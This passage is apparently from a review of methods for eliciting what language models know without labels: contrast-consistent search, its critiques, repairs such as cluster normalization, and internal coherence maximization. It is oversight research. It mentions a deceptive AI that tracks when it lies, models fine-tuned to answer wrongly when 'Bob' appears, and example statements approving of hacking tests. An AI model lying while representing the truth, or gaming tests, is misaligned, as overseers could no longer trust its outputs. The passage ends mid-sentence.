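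CCS was right 71.2% of the time, four points more than calibrated zero-shot, which closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and a probe trained on gold labels. Most of the gain came from T5, where CCS was almost 13 points ahead. It gained an average of just under two points on the other four models, and did worse than calibrated zero-shot on RoBERTa. Burns and colleagues estimate the sampling error at 0.8 points or less, so the four-point gain is unlikely to be due to which questions they sampled. That estimate doesn't cover the choice of models, and a different five could have given a noticeably different average.

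CCS was also less sensitive to wording. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings of the same task, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. On some datasets, a probe trained on a single contrast pair did well, although results varied widely. The researchers ran this test using the wording with the best zero-shot accuracy, which they needed labels to find.

CCS's success was surprising in 2022 because its training procedure had no access to the answers or to what the model would have said. The accuracies are now out of date, since they were measured on models from 2022 or earlier. Researchers have since run CCS on newer models and compared it with internal coherence maximization.

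### When the model's output is wrong

CCS was designed to recover what a model represents even when its output is false. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt. The answers included that Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States in 1955 and that a telescope works using beams emitted by the eye. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question wrongly too.

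On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to represent correct answers internally even when its output is wrong, and CCS seems able to recover them.

A footnote by Burns and colleagues makes that reading doubtful. Replacing the absurd answers with correct ones had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA can't have been doing worse simply because it was copying falsehoods. They suggest that the list may have lowered accuracy just by being unlike the model's usual input. They also looked at which words the model gave high probability after a film review. Without the list, "positive" and "negative" came first. With it, both became less likely and irrelevant words, many of them numbers, became more likely. Several of the absurd answers had contained numbers, and Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence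 that the model was imitating its context after all. But a model that predicts a number instead of a sentiment seems more confused than misled, and a list of correct answers could confuse it in the same way.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that the activations of UnifiedQA separated right answers from wrong ones even when something had disturbed its output. This is useful because prompts can disturb a model in many ways. But it is not evidence about a model that states a falsehood while representing the truth, and the researchers say that they did not test lying or deception. The result also rests on one model. Zero-shot accuracy changed by at most about three points on the other four models in the average, and it rose on GPT-J and RoBERTa. On DeBERTa, the list lowered the accuracy of CCS by 3.1 points and that of zero-shot answers by only 0.8.

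The result also depends on which part of the model the probe reads. The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. When the researchers trained the probe on the decoder, which is closer to the output, the list lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the output itself. This shows that the list also disturbed the activations near the output. The researchers had chosen the encoder for UnifiedQA because it generally gave a lower loss, which can be measured without labels.

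Another experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS can work where the model's output is uninformative. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed the proposed answer in the middle of the text, before a product review. They then read the activations at the end of the text, where the model's predictions should reveal little about the answer. CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this set-up. The experiment used Amazon reviews, one of the easiest datasets for CCS, so it shows that CCS can work in this setting but gives little indication of how often it would.

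### Transfer between datasets

A probe might score well by picking up something peculiar to one dataset. To test for this, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. The transferred probes were competitive with probes trained on the test dataset itself in most cases. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers suggest that easy tasks produce an especially clear difference between right and wrong answers.

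The transferred probe still needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new task, because the researchers subtracted the averages separately for each dataset. Their description also implies that they chose the better reading separately for each test set. If so, a probe whose high values meant "true" for film reviews and "false" for story endings would have counted as transferring successfully. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* was stricter in one respect, training a single probe on many datasets at once. This probe was nearly as accurate as separate probes, at least on datasets that a supervised probe could solve. So CCS finds something that the tasks have in common. It may be truth or what a person would accept as the right answer, since the two coincide on nearly all of these questions.

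### Which layer to read

Burns and colleagues found that CCS worked better in the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than in the last layer. If CCS only recovered what the model was about to say, it should have worked best in the last layer.

For GPT-J, the model in the 2022 experiments that most resembles GPT-3, the choice of layer mattered more than the original results suggested. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* added a few words after the answer, such as "That's right!", so that the last token was no longer the answer. CCS's accuracy fell sharply with the last layer's activations, although a supervised probe still did well. CCS's accuracy fell less with activations from eight layers earlier. The extra words did not affect UnifiedQA's encoder.

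The post tentatively suggests that a model like GPT-J needs its last layer only to predict the next word, so it may drop information about whether the previous sentence was true once that information stops being useful. The post acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the supervised probe kept working. One possibility is that the information was still there but no longer prominent enough for CCS to find without labels.

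### Doing without the consistency loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, contrastive representation clustering (CRC). It starts from the same contrast pairs and subtracts the averages in the same way, then subtracts the activations of each question's "No" text from those of its "Yes" text. In the earlier example with values of 1 and −1, this gives 2 when the right answer is yes and −2 when it is no. The version called CRC-TPC finds the direction in which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component, and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on. It uses no consistency loss, confidence loss or repeated training from random starting points.

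It averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, but did better on RoBERTa, with 65.7% against 62.1%. Another variant, which looks for a direction in which the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%.

The two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Let A be the value of the "Yes" text along some direction and B the value of the "No" text. The variance of the difference is

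Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

This quantity is large when A and B each vary widely, which the confidence loss roughly encourages, and when one tends to be high while the other is low, which the consistency loss roughly encourages. Schouten and Bloem credit this observation to Nora Belrose and colleagues. The observation helps explain why replacing the two penalties with a standard statistical technique lowers the score by only about a point.

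The difference is much larger in some cases. Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on Llama-2-7b at two places in the text. At the answer word, CRC-TPC nearly matched CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable. At the full stop after it, CRC-TPC's accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where the typical CCS probe scored between 92% and 98%. The direction of greatest variation probably represented something other than truth. On two of those datasets, the direction of second-greatest variation was right more than 90% of the time.

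So the penalties do help when truth is not the most prominent difference between the two texts. But most of the accuracy in 2022 came from the contrast pairs, whose texts were built to differ in little besides truth. If the texts also differ in something else, such as whether a particular person would agree with them, nothing in either method favors truth. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that a probe for an arbitrary feature can satisfy the CCS loss.

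## Why consistency does not single out the model's own belief

*How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a post by Collin Burns that accompanied the 2022 paper, gives the fullest argument for why contrast-consistent search should find truth. He argued that a model predicts text better if it tracks whether the text so far is true, because true statements tend to follow other true statements. A capable model therefore probably represents truth in its activations. Neural networks often represent useful features in a simple form, such as a direction that a linear probe can read. Truth is also logically consistent, and Burns expected very few other features to be. A search for logically consistent features should therefore find the model's own view of what is true, or at least a short list of candidates that includes it.

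Farquhar and colleagues accept that models encode a good deal of knowledge, but argue that many other features also pass the consistency test. They analyze mathematically which probes the CCS loss allows and test experimentally which probes training finds.

### A loss that any feature can satisfy

The CCS loss penalises a probe if its probabilities for the two texts in a contrast pair don't add up to 1, and if neither probability is close to 0. Theorem 1 concerns any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0. The rule can be anything at all. Farquhar and colleagues build a probe from it by setting

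p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

Theorem 1 states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its answers are exactly those of h. A coin toss makes a good test case. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of four questions and sets h to 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

| Question | Right answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
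| Are whales fish? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

Substituting the two values into the losses gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0.

The probe's answer is the average ½ [h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h. The coin flips therefore determine every answer, and the probe gets two of the four questions right with a loss of zero. A probe that answered all four correctly would also have a loss of zero, because setting h to 1 when the right answer is yes and to 0 otherwise is another such rule. There are 16 possible rules for four questions and 1,024 for ten, and they all give a loss of zero.

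Consistency does not single out the model's own belief because the loss only compares the two texts within a pair. It would not penalise a probe for answering that cats are mammals and that cats are not animals, because those are answers to different questions.

Theorem 1 leaves open the possibility that a real probe for truth might have a lower loss than one for coin tosses. A real probe passes its result through the function σ, which never gives exactly 0 or 1, so some loss always remains. Theorem 2 closes this gap. It starts from any probe, however imperfect, and any rule we want it to follow. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the rule, we replace each of its two probabilities with 1 minus its value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is still 0.01, but the averaged answer moves from 0.85 to 0.15, from yes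 to no. The resulting probe follows the chosen rule on every question, with exactly the same consistency loss as the original.

For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues had to change the original confidence loss, which rewards only probabilities near 0 and so pushes probes towards low values. Their version rewards probabilities near 1 equally. The conclusion also holds under the original loss, because swapping the two probabilities in a pair flips the answer without changing either penalty.

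### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they don't show that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A linear probe with more weights than training questions can usually reproduce any set of answers to those questions, even answers chosen by coin toss. But it could not predict the toss for a new question, because the model's activations don't depend on the coin. The features to worry about are those the model does represent, because they carry over to new questions.

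The probe that training finds depends on *inductive biases*, meaning whatever makes training settle on one solution when many fit equally well. These include the model, the wording of the prompt and the method of adjusting the weights. Supervised probes also depend on inductive biases, since many probes fit the labelled examples equally well but differ on other inputs. This dependence therefore does not prove that CCS fails. But it removes the reason Burns gave for expecting CCS to succeed, which was based on the logic of truth, so the case for CCS has to rest on experiments.

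### Bananas, sheds and a critic named Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used three models to test which features training favours. The models were T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a next-word predictor with 70 billion weights. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. They also tried CRC-TPC, which uses the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which sorts the questions into two clusters.

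In the first experiment, each text contained a film review and ended by calling it positive or negative. The researchers then added one more word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the others. All the label-free methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. CRC-TPC and k-means instead sorted the reviews by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed". Many of the CCS probes did this with 100% accuracy and others did not, though they differed only in their starting points. A supervised probe still worked, so the activations still contained the review's sentiment.

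The effect varied by dataset and model. On a dataset about the topics of articles, Chinchilla's most prominent difference still corresponded to the right answer, and CRC-TPC and k-means did well despite the added words. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected by the added words, although some of its CCS probes tracked them.

A probe that simply detected "Banana" would incur a large consistency loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same extra word and would get the same probability. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Walter Laurito and colleagues suggest that the distraction works because a model also represents combinations of features, and they cite evidence from Sam Marks that models do this. Suppose one activation is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Among texts that say "positive", half have 1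 and half have −1, so their average is 0, and the same is true of texts that say "negative". CCS subtracts these averages to remove the effect of the answer word, but here that changes nothing. Every "Banana" pair has the values 1 and −1, and every "Shed" pair has −1 and 1. A feature for truth would also have opposite values within each pair, so a probe could use either feature and get the same CCS loss.

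Randomly inserted words like "banana" are unlikely to appear in a real dataset, so the second experiment used a distraction that could occur in practice. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews, whom everyone agrees with and copies. Each review was followed by a sentence saying that Alice thought it was positive, or that she thought it was negative, chosen at random. The text ended with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and mostly failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS probes agreed with one another. The result was similar across Chinchilla's layers and on other datasets. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion about five times.

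This experiment is weak evidence that the probe found a simulated character's beliefs instead of the model's own, and Farquhar and colleagues caution that it may not have. The probe may have detected only whether two words were the same. If Alice thinks the review is positive, her opinion matches the last word of the text when that word is "positive" and differs when it is "negative", so a probe that only compared the two words would predict her opinion perfectly without representing Alice at all. That would make the second experiment a subtler version of the first. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so her answer is a sensible prediction for how the text will continue. Under any of these readings the probe ignored the review, which is a failure for a method meant to find the truth about it.

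The third experiment avoids the problem of matching words, because the prompt never states Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and the prompt contained three worked examples. In the modified version, Alice answered correctly about an album but wrongly about companies, and the prompt gave her dislike of capitalism as the reason. To predict her answer to a new question, the model has to identify that the text is about a company and apply her rule.

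Half of the test questions were about companies. A probe that matched Alice's answers would be wrong about companies and right about everything else, so both of its possible readings would be right half the time, and a researcher who chose between them by accuracy could easily pick the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the reading using only the other topics. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on companies and were still accurate on the other topics. This is the paper's best evidence that CCS can find a character's answers instead of the right ones.

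This result has also held up the worst. CRC-TPC and k-means were still accurate on companies, although plots showed that Alice's rule affected the activations. The probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate under both prompts. On T5-11B, the probes did poorly even without the anti-capitalist Alice, and seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS was accurate throughout.

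### Three ways to word the same question

In the fourth experiment, the researchers worded the prompt in three ways, without inserting a distraction, and used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "professor" prompt first described a Professor Smith, who had instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Lin and colleagues wrote this text for the original benchmark, not to influence probes. The "literal" prompt kept the instructions but left out the professor.

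On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did worse with the default wording than with the other two wordings, and the difference was largest for CRC-TPC and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly no better than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods can't simply be detecting knowledge, since an instruction to read questions literally doesn't change what the model knows.

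One possible reply is that an instruction to avoid myths might cause the model to evaluate whether the input is true, which would change its activations but not its knowledge. Burns and colleagues had always said that CCS works only if the model is making that evaluation. A similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues counts against this reply. They tested Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, many of them meant to mislead. CRC-TPC was right 66% of the time with the default wording and 79% with each of the other two. A supervised probe was right 81% of the time with all three. So at least in this case, the activations separated true from false equally well with every wording, and the instruction only made the difference prominent enough to find without labels.

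In practice, an overseer has to choose a wording. Gold labels make it easy to see which wording works best, but on questions that nobody can answer, the overseer cannot know whether a probe has found the right feature or merely a prominent one. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) shows that CCS can also fail when one answer is right much more often than the other in the training questions.

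### Twenty probes, or one feature

If consistency does not identify truth, the contrast pairs probably explain most of the success of CCS in 2022, since CRC-TPC nearly matched it without a consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with making this point in 2023, and they tested it by comparing the two methods question by question. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are unrelated. In every case, CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests that they respond to much the same features, and it makes it less likely that a future method will avoid the problem just because it has a new justification.

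Farquhar and colleagues also summarize tests of CCS by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that it sometimes learned features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth. A later review beneath Burns's post suggests that CCS learns unrelated features partly because subtracting the averages does not always remove the difference between positive and negative answers.

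In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested whether CCS finds a single truth direction or one of many. He trained 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each to be at right angles to all the earlier ones so that it could not reuse their directions in the activations. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Combinations of these probes also tended to be good probes, so Roger estimated that picking out the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs could take at least 20 yes-or-no choices.

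Burns replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. Roger himself gave a simple example in the discussion. Suppose every true statement has the value 1 in all of a model's activations, and every false one has −1. Then each activation is a perfect probe on its own, and the probes are all at right angles to one another, but they classify every statement the same way. Burns thought something similar explained the 20 probes. He was also encouraged by another of Roger's experiments, in which removing a single direction, the difference between the average true statement and the average false one, left both CCS and supervised probes no better than chance. This suggested to him that there was really only one truth-like feature. Another commenter objected that the result may follow from the geometry of such data in general and reveal little about language models.

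Settling this requires looking for questions on which the 20 probes disagree, especially ones where the truth differs from what most people think. Roger's experiments could not do this because he used only datasets that a supervised probe could solve with at least 90% accuracy, and in those datasets the truth and the popular answer are almost always the same.

### Are there only a few candidates?

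Burns had foreseen that a probe might find a feature like "what a human would say". He replied in the December 2022 post that a model would represent only a few truth-like features consistently, so researchers could list them all and then work out which was the model's own belief. He argued that, for a random question, it might be useful for a model to represent whether the answer is true and whether a human would think so. The model would have little reason to represent whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt mentioned him.

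To make the list, a researcher would find one truth-like feature, then search for others that satisfy the same loss but are uncorrelated with it. Burns guessed that identifying the right entry would take one to three yes-or-no choices, and that even needing ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not be very different. He also gave a reason to expect the model's own belief to be on the list. If a prompt contains very hard questions answered correctly, a model that knows the answers to such questions should continue with more correct answers, and to do that it has to represent what is correct.

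Burns proposed a label-free way to make the last choice, which he credited to Beth Barnes. There will be questions that the model can answer and no human can. On these, a feature for human beliefs should be close to 50/50, while a feature for the model's own belief should be confident. He suggested that if the list also contained what a deceptive AI would say, one could compare how easily a probe predicts the disagreements between the two features from each one's representations. A deceptive AI has to keep track of when it is lying, so its representations should predict them better.

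Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short, because language models represent many features. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions, helps a model predict text from the internet. They also cite Robert Huben, who suggested in 2022 that a model's skill at role-play could give it many truth-like features. Stricter consistency tests would rule out bananas and coin tosses, but not these features, because a sensible person's beliefs are consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect future methods based on consistency to have the same problem.

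Part of this disagreement is about whether a model represents many people's beliefs all the time or only when the text makes them relevant. Burns's claim is about features that are consistently present, and he explicitly made an exception for people the prompt mentions. The prompts in the Alice experiments all mention Alice, so they fall under this exception. The experiments show that a prompt can introduce a misleading feature, but they don't test his claim about ordinary questions. Still, a method for overseers has to work on text that mentions people and their opinions, because much of the important text does.

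Burns's test for human beliefs is more doubtful because it assumes that people are undecided about what they don't know. But people are often confident and wrong, which is why TruthfulQA exists. A feature for popular belief, or for the beliefs of some imagined expert, could give as confident an answer as the model's own about what happens when you crack your knuckles. Burns wrote that the 2022 paper did not demonstrate that anyone could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, and he guessed that the truth-like features in models of the time corresponded very roughly to what a human would say. If he was right, CCS in 2022 was finding what people would say is true, and it did well because the benchmarks asked questions that people can answer.

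Farquhar and colleagues point out that supervised probes have a problem too. Such a probe needs examples of what the model knows, but researchers can only supply examples of what they themselves know, or what they think the model knows. They compare their result with a 2019 finding in another area of machine learning, that a network apparently cannot learn to separate the independent factors behind its data without some supervision. They leave open whether the problems of supervised or unsupervised methods are harder to solve, and ask anyone proposing a new method to test it first on modified prompts like theirs.

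### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS with a method called cluster normalization. Both texts in a pair contain the same distracting word, such as "Banana", but only one of them is true. Averaging the activations of the two texts therefore cancels out truth and keeps the distracting word. The method clusters the pairs by these averages, which ideally puts the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. It then subtracts the average activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster, instead of once for the whole dataset.

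In the earlier example, every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has the value 1 for the combined feature. Its average there is 1, and subtracting it leaves 0. The same happens to the other three combinations, so the distraction disappears, while truth, which varies within each cluster, remains. The table gives average accuracy on Mistral-7B, in percent:

| Test | Method | Ordinary averages | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
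|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Default wording | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| Default wording | CRC-TPC | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| "Professor" wording | CCS | 76 | 76 | 81 |
| "Professor" wording | CRC-TPC | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalization recovers most of the accuracy lost to random words and, for CCS, much of the accuracy lost to Alice's stated opinion. It does not change sensitivity to wording, where there is no added word to remove. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion misled ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

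Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the repair cannot help with the problem that matters most for eliciting beliefs. Suppose a model represents what a grandmother would believe about each statement. She would accept one text in a pair and reject the other, so her verdicts cancel out when the pair is averaged, just as truth does. The clusters therefore don't reflect her opinion, and subtracting their averages removes neither her opinion nor the truth.

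### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

The experiments with Alice test whether a prompt can mislead a probe. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead tested whether a probe can stay right when the model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly whenever the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular kind of mistake whenever the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 22 + 59 = 91 true. In the sentiment task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. They used 12 datasets and eight base models, making 96 "quirky" models in total.

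The main test combined two difficulties. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then worked out how much of the possible improvement each probe had achieved:

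share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on the hard questions in Alice's contexts. A share of 0% means the probe is no better than Bob, and 100% means it matches the model's performance as Alice.

| Probe | Training questions | Labels | Share recovered |
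|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | Yes | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | Yes | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | Alice's easy questions | Yes | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | No | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | Alice's easy questions | No | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | No | 15% |
| CRC-TPC | All questions | No | 36% |

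Logistic regression is the standard supervised probe, and the difference in means is the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79. So the models still represented the right answer when they gave Bob's wrong one, and a probe trained on easy, trustworthy cases could usually find it.

CCS recovered just over half of the gap without labels, although the researchers used labels to decide which of its two groups was the true one. The last two rows weaken the case for label-free methods, whose main attraction is that an overseer can train them on the hard questions themselves. Burns had made this argument when defending CCS against the charge of overfitting. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS this way, it recovered only 15%, and they concluded that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. A plausible reason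 is that the full set mixes Alice's and Bob's contexts and easy and hard questions, which gives the activations other prominent differences for a probe to find.

Varying the prompt wording hurt CCS similarly. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% with a single template for each task. With a random mixture of at least ten templates, it recovered nothing, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct raised CCS to 52%.

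CCS and CRC-TPC do have an advantage over probes trained with labels, in that they rarely learned to predict the model's output instead of the truth. Probes trained with labels sometimes did, particularly in later layers, because the output matches the truth wherever Alice appears. If a label-free probe did well on the questions it was trained on, it usually did well on Bob's too, so an overseer who could check the easy questions would have some warning of failure. Mallen and colleagues suggest building a supervised method with the same tendency.

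It is less clear how far this result carries over to a real overseer. The experiment tested whether probes track the truth or the model's own output, and the best probes tracked the truth. It did not test whether they track the truth or the overseer's beliefs, because every label in Alice's easy questions was correct and Bob's errors look nothing like a labeller's. The human simulator from the vault example would match the labels on all the easy questions and go wrong only where people do, and nothing in this experiment required a probe to avoid behaving like it.

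### Probing work since 2025

Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for consistency relative to how much the activations vary. This turns CCS into an *eigenproblem*, a standard calculation that directly gives a set of directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. Their method is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't train from random starting points, so its result doesn't depend on the starting point as the "Banana" probes did. They also describe CCS as a test of whether a model represents a binary feature, such as whether a sentence is true. This description is more modest than the one Burns and colleagues gave in 2022, and it fits the theorems better.

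*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wider problem of eliciting knowledge from AI systems that may know far more than their developers or users. It defines honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs about the world. As the title indicates, Friedl, Ward and colleagues are more pessimistic than Farquhar and colleagues, who left room for a future method to succeed.

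Solving an eigenproblem gives something like the list of candidates that Burns wanted, ranked in order. This would be a practical way to test his claim that there are only a few candidates, by checking how many of the leading directions behave like truth across many subjects. But the ranking reflects how strongly each direction separates the two texts in a pair. Directions that track the right answer, Alice's answer or whether two words match can all do that, so someone still has to decide which direction represents the model's own belief.

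## Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels in which a base model can predict each label from the others. It uses the model's predictions in ordinary text, not its activations. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels or put them in its prompt as worked examples. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in June 2025. Collin Burns, who had introduced contrast-consistent search, also worked on it.

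Labels chosen by coin toss can satisfy the CCS loss, but they score badly in ICM because the model can't predict one question's label from the others. ICM therefore avoids the simplest objection that Farquhar and colleagues raised against CCS. Their worry that a method might find a simulated person's opinions instead of the model's beliefs still applies, because a person's opinions can often be predicted from one another too.

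### The score

ICM starts with unlabelled items. In TruthfulQA, each item is a question and a proposed answer followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is True or False. In Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant responses, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others. To compute it, the researchers take one item, put all the other items and their labels in the prompt, and record the probability that the model gives to the item's current label. They repeat this for every item in the set D and add up the logarithms:

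P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples).

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. A label that the model predicts with certainty adds 0, and one it gives a 50% probability adds −0.69. The score is high when the labels all seem to follow one rule that the model can infer from the examples.

*Logical consistency* is a count of contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j), where c(i, j) is 1 if the labels of items i and j contradict each other and 0 if they don't.

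People write simple rules for what counts as a contradiction. Two solutions to the same maths problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that on TruthfulQA, two different answers to the same question could not both be counted as correct.

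The full score combines the two quantities:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues always started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 30 or 20 when the search was slow. They based this choice on search speed, so they needed no gold labels to make it.

### Four statements about lying and code

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements that compare lying with honesty, and hacking tests with writing correct code. Hacking a test means making a program pass it without solving the problem. The statements could be worded like this:

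1. Being honest is better than lying.
2. Lying is better than being honest.
3. Writing correct code is better than hacking the tests.
4. Hacking the tests is better than writing correct code.

The table shows the scores for four ways of labelling them. **The probabilities are invented**, and to simplify the arithmetic, every label in a set has the same probability given the other three.

| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | View they express | Probability of each label (invented) | P(D) | I(D) | U(D), α = 50 | U(D), α = 20 |
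|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | Honesty and correct code | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 | −4.1 |
| True, False, False, True | Honesty and hacking | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 | −28.5 |
| False, True, False, True | Lying and hacking | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0 | −32.5 | −13.0 |
| True, True, True, True | Everything | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 | −5.6 |

The view that honesty and hacking are both good scores badly because few people hold it, so the label on one topic makes the label on the other harder to predict. Approval of lying and approval of hacking go together better, since an unscrupulous person might approve of both. In this example, that pair still scores lower than approval of honesty and correct code, but that is because of the numbers chosen. With a real model, the gap between these two pairs depends on what the model learned from its training text.

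Labelling every statement True gives the highest predictability, because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. After three examples that end in "True", a model predicts that the fourth will too, whatever the statement is. Without the consistency term, this uninformative labelling would score highest at any α.

With the term, the result depends on α. The set contains two contradictory pairs, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it loses 4 points. That is enough for honesty and correct code to win at α = 20, but not at α = 50. This may explain why Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, and why they added a separate step to repair them. Their rule, as worded, also has a gap, because it forbids labeling two contradictory statements True but allows labeling every statement False.

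### The search

Four statements have 16 possible sets of labels, but 1,000 statements have about 10³⁰¹, too many to score. ICM uses a search inspired by *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse solution, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck in a poor one.

The search begins by giving random labels to a few randomly chosen items, typically eight. Wen and colleagues found that starting with no labels left the model without enough context to understand the task. Starting with random labels or zero-shot predictions for every item often trapped the search in a bad set. After that, each round has four steps:

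1. Pick an item, which may already have a label. An unlabelled item with a logical connection to a labelled one is much more likely to come up, for example by a factor of 100.
2. Put the other labelled items in the prompt and give the new item whichever label the model finds more likely.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two items, and adopt the best one if it raises the score.
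4. Compare the score of the new set with that of the old one. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If its score is lower, keep it only with a certain probability.

Suppose the random start has labelled "Lying is better than being honest" True and "Writing correct code is better than hacking the tests" True. The search then picks "Being honest is better than lying", and the model labels it True as well, which contradicts the first label. The repair step chooses the consistent pair of labels that fits best with the label on code. Here that pair is True for honesty and False for lying, so the label on the lying statement changes to False. If the model gave each of the two starting labels a probability of 0.4 and now gives each of the three labels 0.9 (these numbers are invented too), the score at α = 50 rises from −91.6 to −15.8, so the search keeps the new set.

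The search repairs contradictions between labels before it compares scores, so a correct new label may overturn wrong old ones. Without the repair, a correct label that contradicted several wrong ones would lower the score, and the search would probably reject it. *Bootstrapping*, in its simplest form, also uses a model's own predictions as examples for its next predictions, but it never changes earlier labels.

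When the score falls by an amount d, the search keeps the new set with probability e^(−d/T). The temperature T falls as the rounds n go by:

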